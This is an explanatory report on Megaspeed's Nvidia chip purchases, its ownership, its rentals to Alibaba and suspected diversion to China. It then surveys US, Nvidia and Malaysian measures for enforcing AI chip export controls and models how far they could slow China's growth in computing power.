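Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese game company, changed owners twice in 2023, then bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware and rented some of it to Alibaba. Officials and journalists suspect that people in China still control it, that it bought chips on Alibaba's behalf, and that it sent some of them into China. Of these, only sending chips into China would be smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of early December 2026, US authorities had announced no charges against it and had not found that it violated the export rules.

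### How a Chinese subsidiary became a Singapore company

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of the game developer 7Road. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

In March 2023, the subsidiary took the name Megaspeed, and all its shares went to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director. She had previously been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road.

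Her company held the shares for about eight months. By November 2023, they belonged to a company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman also known as James Tan. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) identifies Megaspeed's owner as Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

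The headquarters test took effect that same month, and BIS had published it in October. The timing is consistent with an attempt to qualify as a non-Chinese customer. That would not in itself be unlawful, because a company may change owners to meet a legal test if the change is real.

There are reasons to doubt that this one was. Journalists at The Straits Times could not find Tan. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) reports that the address of another company he owns was a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company. A reporter found two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office. A human resources manager there told The New York Times that Tan was never at the office, and that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited.

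The Singapore government described Alice Huang as one of Megaspeed's "key controllers" when it investigated the company in 2025, well over a year after she gave up her registered shares. It suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025. In May 2026, Culper Research, a short seller that stands to profit if Nvidia's share price falls, quoted an employee as saying that she was "actually still our boss".

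Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, and that it had no Chinese shareholders. The company register supports the ownership claim, but the headquarters test also depends on where Megaspeed itself is headquartered. If that means where senior managers make decisions, a company with a nearly empty Singapore office and directors in China could count as Chinese no matter who holds its shares. Secret ownership by Alice Huang would matter less, because the test refers to a parent company and she is an individual.

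### How much hardware Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data in Bloomberg's investigation. The data covered about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. That is about $33,800 per chip, including the rest of the server.

ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more but does not say what period or countries this covers. At the same average price, $7.5 billion would buy about 222,000 chips.

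The $4.6 billion and $7.5 billion figures probably measure different things. Culper Research also found a total of $4.6 billion, but for imports by one Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, from December 2024 through January 2026, according to an excerpt published by Hedge Fund Alpha. The New York Times reports that Megaspeed had already bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in the three months from late June 2024. Together, these purchases and Speedmatrix's imports come to about $5.6 billion, not counting any Indonesian imports. The other $1.9 billion of the $7.5 billion could be imports by other subsidiaries, later deliveries or orders that had not arrived. On this evidence, $4.6 billion is a well-documented minimum for hardware delivered by late 2025, while $7.5 billion is plausible but harder to check.

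Megaspeed could not have paid for all this from its own funds, so someone else must have provided most of the money or credit. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. During 2024, its assets grew from $33 million to about $3 billion and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, but its cash-flow statement showed only $844,555 spent on investing activities.

### Alibaba's prepayments

Part of the money seems to have come from Alibaba, which also rented Megaspeed's chips. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that buys computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia. According to Reuters reporting cited in NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's $4.2 Bn Deal Lands Its Singapore Unit On US Blacklist*, Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for such capacity and took some assets as collateral. Nobody has published Megaspeed's share of that sum.

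Apex's accounts, as quoted by Culper Research, fit this description. At the end of March 2025, Apex owed Alibaba $4.2 billion in loans and had prepaid more than $4.1 billion, so it had passed on nearly everything it borrowed. In June 2024, Speedmatrix, which had not yet started operating, pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. Its large server shipments began the same month.

Alibaba did not become Speedmatrix's parent through the prepayment or the pledge, so Speedmatrix would not count as Chinese on that ground under the headquarters test. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the data center industry, where operators often need a customer's commitment before they can afford the hardware.

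BIS has a better argument under its broad reading of "for an entity", which includes indirect purchases. If Apex's money paid for Speedmatrix's servers, and Alibaba had first claim on both the computing power and the business, Alibaba came close to being the buyer.

Megaspeed could reply that Alibaba had paid in advance for a service and had not bought the chips. That reply is convincing if Alibaba was one of many customers, but much less so if its prepayment covered the full cost of a cluster that only it would use. The contracts would show which was the case, but neither company has published them. The human resources manager said only that most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese.

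### What each test would have required

The table shows how the rules apply to deliveries of powerful chips to Megaspeed or its subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The last column is based on the assumption that Alibaba was the tenant.

| Period | Registered owner | Result based on ownership or location | Result based on rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | 7Road | No license ordinarily needed, because the headquarters test did not yet exist | No license ordinarily needed under the usual reading of the 2009 opinion |
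| March to November 16, 2023 | Alice Huang's company, then Tan's | Same | Same |
| November 17, 2023 to mid-January 2025 | Tan's company | License needed if Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China | License needed, on BIS's disputed reading, if Alibaba bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of the data center |
| Mid-January 2025 to November 18, 2026 | Tan's company | Same, according to BIS's later guidance | Same claim, but weaker because of BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
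| November 19 to 22, 2026 | Tan's company | License needed for any controlled chip, because of the country | License also needed if Alibaba and other Chinese companies got more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| Since November 23, 2026 | Tan's company | License needed for anything subject to the EAR, because of the Entity List | Same as in the row above |

7Road's sale of its Singapore subsidiary made the biggest difference. If 7Road had kept it, suppliers would have needed licenses for all the chips they delivered from November 17, 2023, and BIS would almost certainly have refused to grant them. After the sale, a supplier that relied on the company register could conclude that it needed no license.

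The 2023 test required knowledge, so that supplier might also have a defense if Megaspeed turned out to be Chinese. Whether there were warning signs is disputed. Aaron Bartnick, a White House technology official under President Biden, told The New York Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including over its ownership, but Nvidia officials said it raised none.

The November 2026 rule makes Alibaba's exact share of the capacity much less important, because Alibaba would cross the new threshold by renting 334 B200s, about 0.25% of the chips in Bloomberg's count. Suppliers would also have to ask whether persons in China have direct or indirect control, so the questions about Alice Huang, the directors and the pledge to Apex would become relevant.

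### The suspicion of smuggling

In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Sedenak Tech Park, Malaysia, and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. This worried US officials because companies sometimes show inspectors boxed servers and then ship them elsewhere. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

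Bloomberg later found a gap between the amount of hardware Megaspeed had imported and the data center capacity it declared, according to Tom's Hardware. By a rough calculation, if all 136,000 chips were in standard eight-chip H100 servers drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, they would need about 173 megawatts, not counting cooling. Megaspeed rented 18 megawatts from DayOne and at one point planned to rent another 68.4 from Bridge Data Centres, according to ChinaTalk. Together, these would power about half the chips.

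The other half did not necessarily go to China. Megaspeed also used data centers in Indonesia, and some chips may have been waiting for buildings or electricity. Nvidia says it inspected Megaspeed's sites several times and accounted for all the chips. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that any had reached China illegally.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, also treats Megaspeed separately from the smuggling it documented. It traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It presents Megaspeed as a case of opaque ownership and says only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the smuggling, but $13.4 million is less than a third of one percent of Megaspeed's documented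 imports. A company that could lawfully rent its chips to Chinese customers also had less reason to smuggle them.

### The official record

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarized in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

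The two departments published this account on November 17, 2026. They promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They also cited 17 people charged in six smuggling investigations, but did not identify any of them as a defendant in the Megaspeed case.

Nvidia's decision may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterward. He also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, including Speedmatrix, which imported most of the known hardware.

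The trade data conflict on this point. The New York Times found that shipments of advanced Nvidia chips had stopped by late July 2025, after totaling about $1 billion over the preceding nine months. Culper Research counted $4.6 billion from December 2024 through January 2026. Either large deliveries continued after Nvidia's decision, as McGuire says, or the two counts cover different goods. Deliveries could have continued without Nvidia breaking its own ban, because other companies build and sell servers containing its chips.

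BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. It cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing products, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Because the listing was based on risk, BIS did not have to find that any of the seven had diverted a chip. The notice did not name any products or recipients.

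BIS probably named the subsidiaries individually because the Affiliates Rule, which would have covered them automatically, was suspended. Listing Apex does not restrict its parent, Alibaba, and would not even under the Affiliates Rule. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

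BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia banned it. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four departments had wanted the listing for months but "commerce has the pen". The Commerce Department has not explained the delay. Agencies sometimes wait to avoid alerting the people they are investigating, but BIS had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Until the listing, the main barrier aimed specifically at Megaspeed was Nvidia's ban, which Nvidia could reverse and other sellers did not have to follow.

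Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute a company for lying to a supplier. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the US listing that the investigation would continue.

### Aivres, a seller with Chinese owners

Most of the servers that Speedmatrix imported came from Aivres, the Californian company that also supplied the Indonesian cluster rented to INF Tech. Culper Research attributes $4.0 billion of its $4.6 billion total to Aivres, which was formerly called Inspur Systems. BIS put the Chinese server maker Inspur Group on the Entity List in 2023 and added six of its subsidiaries in March 2025, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

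The Chinese owner in this case is on the seller's side. A supplier needs a license to export a chip to Inspur, but Nvidia does not export anything when it sells the same chip to Aivres in California. Aivres does export the finished server when it ships it to Malaysia, but the license tests apply to the companies buying, receiving or using the server, not to the exporter's shareholders. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres can buy Nvidia's chips freely.

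Bringing back the Affiliates Rule would not obviously change this. The rule covers only foreign companies, and Aivres is American. The New York Times calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent. That stake would also be too small for the rule to apply, unless the parent is itself on the list.

Aivres's ownership would matter if it received chips abroad. For example, if its ultimate parent is in China, the headquarters test would require a license for H100 servers that Aivres bought for its own data center in Johor, Malaysia. But Aivres is itself headquartered in California, so it might still qualify for the US exemption from the separate license requirement for Malaysia.

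One argument for leaving Aivres alone is that US courts can reach it, and US authorities can inspect its records more easily than those of a distributor in Malaysia. The argument against is that a restricted Chinese company can profit from its sales, and the government relies on exporters to question their customers. ChinaTalk cites a New York Times investigation that found Aivres had shipped more than $5 billion of US technology abroad, so its checks on customers are important.

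One of Aivres's shipments to Speedmatrix, in June 2024, contained $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers, and BIS restricted it in October 2023. The shipment might have been intended for Chinese tenants who already used H800s, or Aivres might have been selling old stock. If BIS decided to penalize past deliveries to Speedmatrix, it would probably start with Aivres as the exporter, and would have to show what Aivres knew about Megaspeed's managers or Alibaba's role.

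### Moonshot's use of servers in Thailand

In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, of using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. If the accusation is true, Moonshot could have rented the servers or bought them through a foreign subsidiary, without any chips being smuggled into China.

If a Moonshot subsidiary owned the servers, their supplier would have needed a license under the headquarters test, as BIS had confirmed two months earlier. If a Thai company owned them and rented them out, it was less clear in July whether the supplier needed a license. Before the November rule, the supplier would in practice have needed one only on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule, most likely under its 50 percent test. If Moonshot rented 40 percent of a large site, the arrangement could have been lawful even if the accusation was entirely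 accurate.

The November rule makes the same rental much harder to arrange, but it requires the companies that supply or operate the servers to get the license. Moonshot would not violate the rule just by renting the servers, though it could be liable if it helped cause a violation, for example by hiding its identity from the operator.

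## How enforcement could close the gaps

BIS can act against a rental like Moonshot's only after it learns who is using the servers, and most of the companies that know are outside the United States. BIS has several ways to stop a buyer it has identified, but it depends heavily on suppliers, data centers and foreign governments to find the others.

### Letters, listings and license conditions

An "is informed" letter is the quickest way to stop a particular sale, because it takes effect without a new rule. In August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia such a letter about exports of its most powerful chips to China, six weeks before it issued the first general AI chip rule. BIS could send one today about a rental too small for the general rules. But it would have to learn of the plan in time, and the data center's operator could buy from a server maker that had received no letter.

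Adding a company to the Entity List binds every supplier of goods subject to the EAR. BIS decides on additions with other departments, including State, Defense and Energy. They need specific facts suggesting that a company poses a significant risk, but not proof that it broke the law. BIS added 142 names in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

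Listing companies one by one is slower than creating them. In Singapore, a founder can usually register a company within a day or two. BIS has to find the company, collect evidence, persuade the other departments and publish the listing, and by then the company may have all the chips it wants. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, imported $4.6 billion of hardware in 14 months by Culper Research's count, or about $330 million a month. At that rate, a three-month delay in listing a similar company would let through about $1 billion of servers, which the listing would not recover.

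Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times say Chinese AI companies are already seeking access to American and European data centers through local companies with no obvious links to China. If BIS listed one of these companies, its backers could form another. Restoring the Affiliates Rule would help only if listed parties owned at least half of the new company.

If every data center that received controlled chips had to tell BIS who ultimately owned it and its large tenants, and report any changes, BIS could search for people as well as company names. Suppliers already have to ask about data centers' customers, but each supplier sees only the answers it gets. With reports from every data center, BIS could look for a director, address or lender it knew from an earlier case, perhaps before a new company received its first large delivery. It would also learn when a Beijing company bought a tenant,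 even if the purchase required no license. And because the EAR prohibit false statements to BIS, it could penalize a false report without first deciding whether the rental needed a license.

The reports would have to name the people who direct a company or finance most of its purchases, not just its registered owner. A report naming Tan Yong Pong as Megaspeed's owner would have matched the company register without showing who ran the business. American companies would also have to file reports. The Treasury Department collects owners' names under a separate law against money laundering, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States.

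BIS can use license conditions to control what happens after delivery. In a license for a Malaysian data center, it could cap the computing power available to Chinese tenants, require a monthly list of tenants and reserve a right to inspect. The November rule gives it many more chances to do this, because most deliveries to Malaysia now need a license. BIS cannot attach conditions to deliveries that need no license, such as those to an American cloud company in Malaysia or to a Norwegian data center that has hidden its Chinese tenants. Conditions are also harder to enforce once an operator has all the chips it needs, because BIS's main threat against a foreign company is to cut off future supplies.

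### Inspections, self-disclosure and informants

BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, Mondaq reports. Only 54 took place before shipment. The 25 export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks, or about 65 each. The checks covered all the goods BIS controls, not just AI chips.

An inspector can count servers and compare serial numbers, which helps against smuggling, though someone could move the servers the following week. But to find out who rents them, the inspector needs contracts, invoices and account records, which a foreign operator may refuse to provide or may have promised its customers to keep secret.

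Voluntary self-disclosure can give BIS records that no inspector would find, because the company searches its own files. It works best with companies that made a mistake and expect to need licenses again. A company set up to hide a Chinese buyer is unlikely to report itself.

An accountant or office manager may know who really gives the orders at a company, which BIS often cannot learn from a company register. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helped BIS collect. On a penalty as large as Applied Materials' $252 million, the award would be between $25 million and $76 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

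### Penalties

Under the 2018 Act, the maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation (about $374,000 after inflation adjustments through 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a willful violation, a court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company or person from trading in anything subject to the EAR.

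Civil penalties alone may not deter smugglers. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally, but one reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A dealer who bought and sold at those prices would gain $2.2 million. If BIS valued the transaction at $600,000, the maximum civil penalty would be $1.2 million, less than the gain. If BIS used the $2.8 million price, the maximum would be $5.6 million, but smuggling would still be profitable on average unless the dealer had at least a 39 percent chance of being fined that much. Prison and the seizure of profits are more important against smugglers. Civil penalties probably work better against cloud companies and server makers, which have assets and future business to protect.

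BIS's recent penalty totals are less impressive than they look because two cases account for most of the civil penalties. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In the 2025 fiscal year, one case against the chip-design software company Cadence produced $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports more than $258 million in civil penalties for the first six and a half months of the next fiscal year, nearly all of which must have come from Applied Materials. BIS has shown that it can collect large sums from American companies over software and chipmaking machines, but it has yet to do so from a foreign company over rented computing power.

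Pending legislation in Congress could raise fines for export violations, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, has asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The extension would matter for the longest rentals, because the current limit for penalizing the original delivery can expire while the customer is still using the chips.

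### Nvidia's 51 percent condition and audits of tenants

Nvidia can refuse a customer without showing that a sale would be illegal. For new contracts worldwide, it reportedly demands that cloud companies get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese customers. Sales staff delivered this demand verbally, and apparently not in any official document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the demand.

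The figure resembles BIS's 50 percent test, but Nvidia looks at a cloud company's whole business, while BIS looks at who uses a particular data center. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to ByteDance and satisfy Nvidia if it charged every customer the same price. ByteDance would still have about 77.6 million aggregate TPP, more than six times the threshold in section 744.24. The operator could also rent chips to a Singapore reseller that served Chinese developers and count the reseller as a non-Chinese customer.

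Even so, the condition has affected the market. TechRadar reports that a Singapore-based cloud provider told the Financial Times it was hard to find enough international customers outside the United States. Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026. But the condition is unwritten, so Nvidia can easily drop it, and AMD does not have to follow it.

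Independent audits could check claims that Nvidia otherwise has to take on trust. An auditor could examine contracts, payments and login records without reading customers' data or code. Those records might show that a Singapore startup with ten employees was using 5,000 chips, that a Shanghai company paid its bills, and that most of its users logged in from China. These clues can mislead, since a company can route its traffic through another country or pay through an affiliate. An auditor chosen and paid by the data center also has a reason to overlook problems. BIS could require auditors to be independent, as it does for the laboratories that test H200s.

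### What a location check can and cannot show

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips when BIS inspects a site, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

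EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses data from the servers and the delay in communicating with them. Nvidia has not fully explained how it will verify locations during an inspection, but the delay can show the maximum distance to a chip. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply 2 milliseconds later, the signal took at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within about 200 kilometers, which is consistent with a data center in Johor. A reply over fiber from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delay.

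The answer must also come from the right chip. Fleet Intelligence can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), but the article does not list this feature for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Answers for those chips may therefore be easier to fake. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported, by Bloomberg's count. Nvidia has not announced a penalty for cloud companies that fail to install it.

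Even a perfect location check would not identify who is renting a chip, because renting a chip does not move it. A chip in Johor gives the same result whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or ByteDance. Data on how heavily the chip is working cannot identify the customer either. Location checks could still help an auditor test an operator's records. If the checks found 10,000 chips at a site and the tenants' contracts covered only 7,000, the operator would have to explain what the other 3,000 were doing.

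Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would also require chipmakers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

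The Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the annual defense bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law in early December because Congress still had to pass the final bill, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

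The same package includes the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added the act's provisions on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill. Eastland says the bill's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent.

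### BIS's capacity and the government's will

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million. It wants to hire 290 more agents and increase the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. At the current rate per officer, 65 officers could do about 4,200 checks a year.

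BIS has said less about speeding up licensing. Mondaq found nothing in the budget request about the existing backlog, and it cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. BIS expects the November rule to add about 100 applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. That seems low, since the rule can require a license for even a single chip in any of five countries. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data center projects, although some belong to exempt American companies or will not use controlled chips.

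A delayed decision by BIS can stop a rental as effectively as a refusal. If BIS has not decided on an existing operator's application by February 17, 2027, the operator will have to cut off its Chinese tenant or risk losing future supplies. BIS repeated that deadline in guidance released on December 1, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Slow decisions would also hold up chips for a Malaysian hospital with no Chinese tenants.

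The Commerce Department's leaders may not want to strictly enforce a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed. ChinaTalk questions whether Commerce will use the power it was given, citing accusations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled a crackdown on diversion and Trump's successful pressure on Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. But Oracle's lease to Tencent apparently ended because of US officials' concerns before the rule existed, so at least part of the government was willing to act.

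The new Congress will probably investigate how BIS uses the rule. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 3, and their incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of Nvidia and chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. Committees can demand documents and testimony about, for example, why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed. They can also request licensing records like those Brian Mast published in November. But they cannot order BIS to refuse a license unless Congress changes the law, which would require Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

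Regulators will also need a way to judge whether the rule is working. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that it is unclear how BIS will measure success. The number of license applications would be a poor measure, because the worst evaders don't apply. A better measure would be the share of capacity at large foreign data centers that BIS can match to identified customers.

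### Malaysia's cooperation

Malaysia can require data centers to disclose information that BIS has difficulty getting. It plans to make them report their chip imports, electricity use, location, operator and large cloud customers. They will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the government does not expect to introduce the data center bill in parliament until 2027.

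For now, the trade ministry has no details of operators' customers in China. An analyst at MBSB Research told the newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements and that those providing only space and power might not know who ultimately used the chips. A disclosure law could override the confidentiality agreements, but operators would still have to find out who their tenants' customers were.

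Electricity data could expose a company that imported thousands of chips and then used almost no power, but it could not give an accurate count of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the power rating of an H100 as 700 watts and that of a B200 as 1,000 watts. Ten megawatts could therefore supply about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s at their rated power, and accounting for other equipment and idle chips widens the range.

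Malaysia's existing 2025 controls cover the movement of US-origin chips out of the country, not their use by foreign customers. On November 12, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he could not see what law would allow an investigation of Speedmatrix if it had bought chips for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Less than a week later, Malaysia was investigating the company, CNA reports in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Johari said the government needed evidence, such as shipping manifests, before it could accuse anyone of reexporting chips. US agencies may have to share more information if they want Malaysia to act.

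After BIS put Speedmatrix on the Entity List, Malaysia promised to tell data centers not to host or serve the listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That promise goes further than the listing, which mainly restricts the supply of goods, software and technology. Malaysia has a strong interest in staying on good terms with Washington, because data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. But it could lose some of that investment if its rules drive tenants away.

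### How much the rule could slow China

ChinaTalk has modeled how much the November rule could delay the growth of China's computing power. In the model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented capacity that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. With a three-month delay, for example, Chinese companies would reach in June the computing power they would otherwise have reached in March.

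The model counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented chips abroad, but leaves out the November changes to the foundry rules. It measures computing power, not the quality of AI models, which Chinese developers can improve by training on American models' answers or by using stolen weights.

The amount of rented capacity the rule stops depends on how much the rule legally covers, how much of the covered capacity BIS licenses, and how much evades the rule. That amount is the model's largest unknown and explains about half of the spread in its results. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all of the large rented clusters it can identify, unless BIS broadly interprets the exclusion for recommender systems.

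The table shows how these factors could combine. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes a delay of 1.1 months for every 10 points.

| Scenario | Covered by the rule | Share of that licensed by BIS | Share of the rest that evades the rule | Rented capacity stopped | Delay by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 68 percent | About 7.5 months |
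| Moderate enforcement | 95 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent | 47 percent | About 5 months |
| Moderate enforcement with a broad recommender exclusion | 50 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent | 25 percent | About 2.7 months |

Beijing could reduce the delay by letting in more of the chips that BIS has already licensed. The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, if real, equals half the rented capacity that ChinaTalk estimates, measured by total processing performance (TPP). Chinese import policy could therefore matter about as much as American enforcement.

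Early reports from Chinese developers suggest a strictly enforced rule would have a large effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. The same person said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe. Most countries there have no separate license requirement like Malaysia's, so a supplier with no reason to suspect that Moonshot was the customer would usually not need a license.

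Reports of delays at another developer, Zhipu (Z.AI), are weaker evidence. Its GLM-5.5 model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping Chinese developers from training on American models' answers.

### The objection that buyers will turn to Chinese chips

According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, Nvidia argues that the United States will lose the AI race if the world's cloud companies use foreign chips, because the models and applications "will be foreign-built as well". Tighter rules could encourage the use of foreign chips outside China as well as inside it, since a data center in Malaysia or Brazil may prefer a Chinese chip to waiting months for a BIS license.

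The main reply is that China cannot yet make enough chips to meet this demand. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough capacity for training. Huawei therefore has few chips to spare for Malaysia. BIS has also warned since May 2025 that using certain Huawei AI chips may violate the EAR, which should discourage foreign data centers from buying them.

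This reply may soon be out of date. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Huawei plans two new AI chips that year, although their specifications still trail those of Nvidia's best. If DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei hardware succeeds, China's remaining problem will be how many chips its factories can produce. That depends more on US and allied controls on chipmaking machines than on whether Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Johor.
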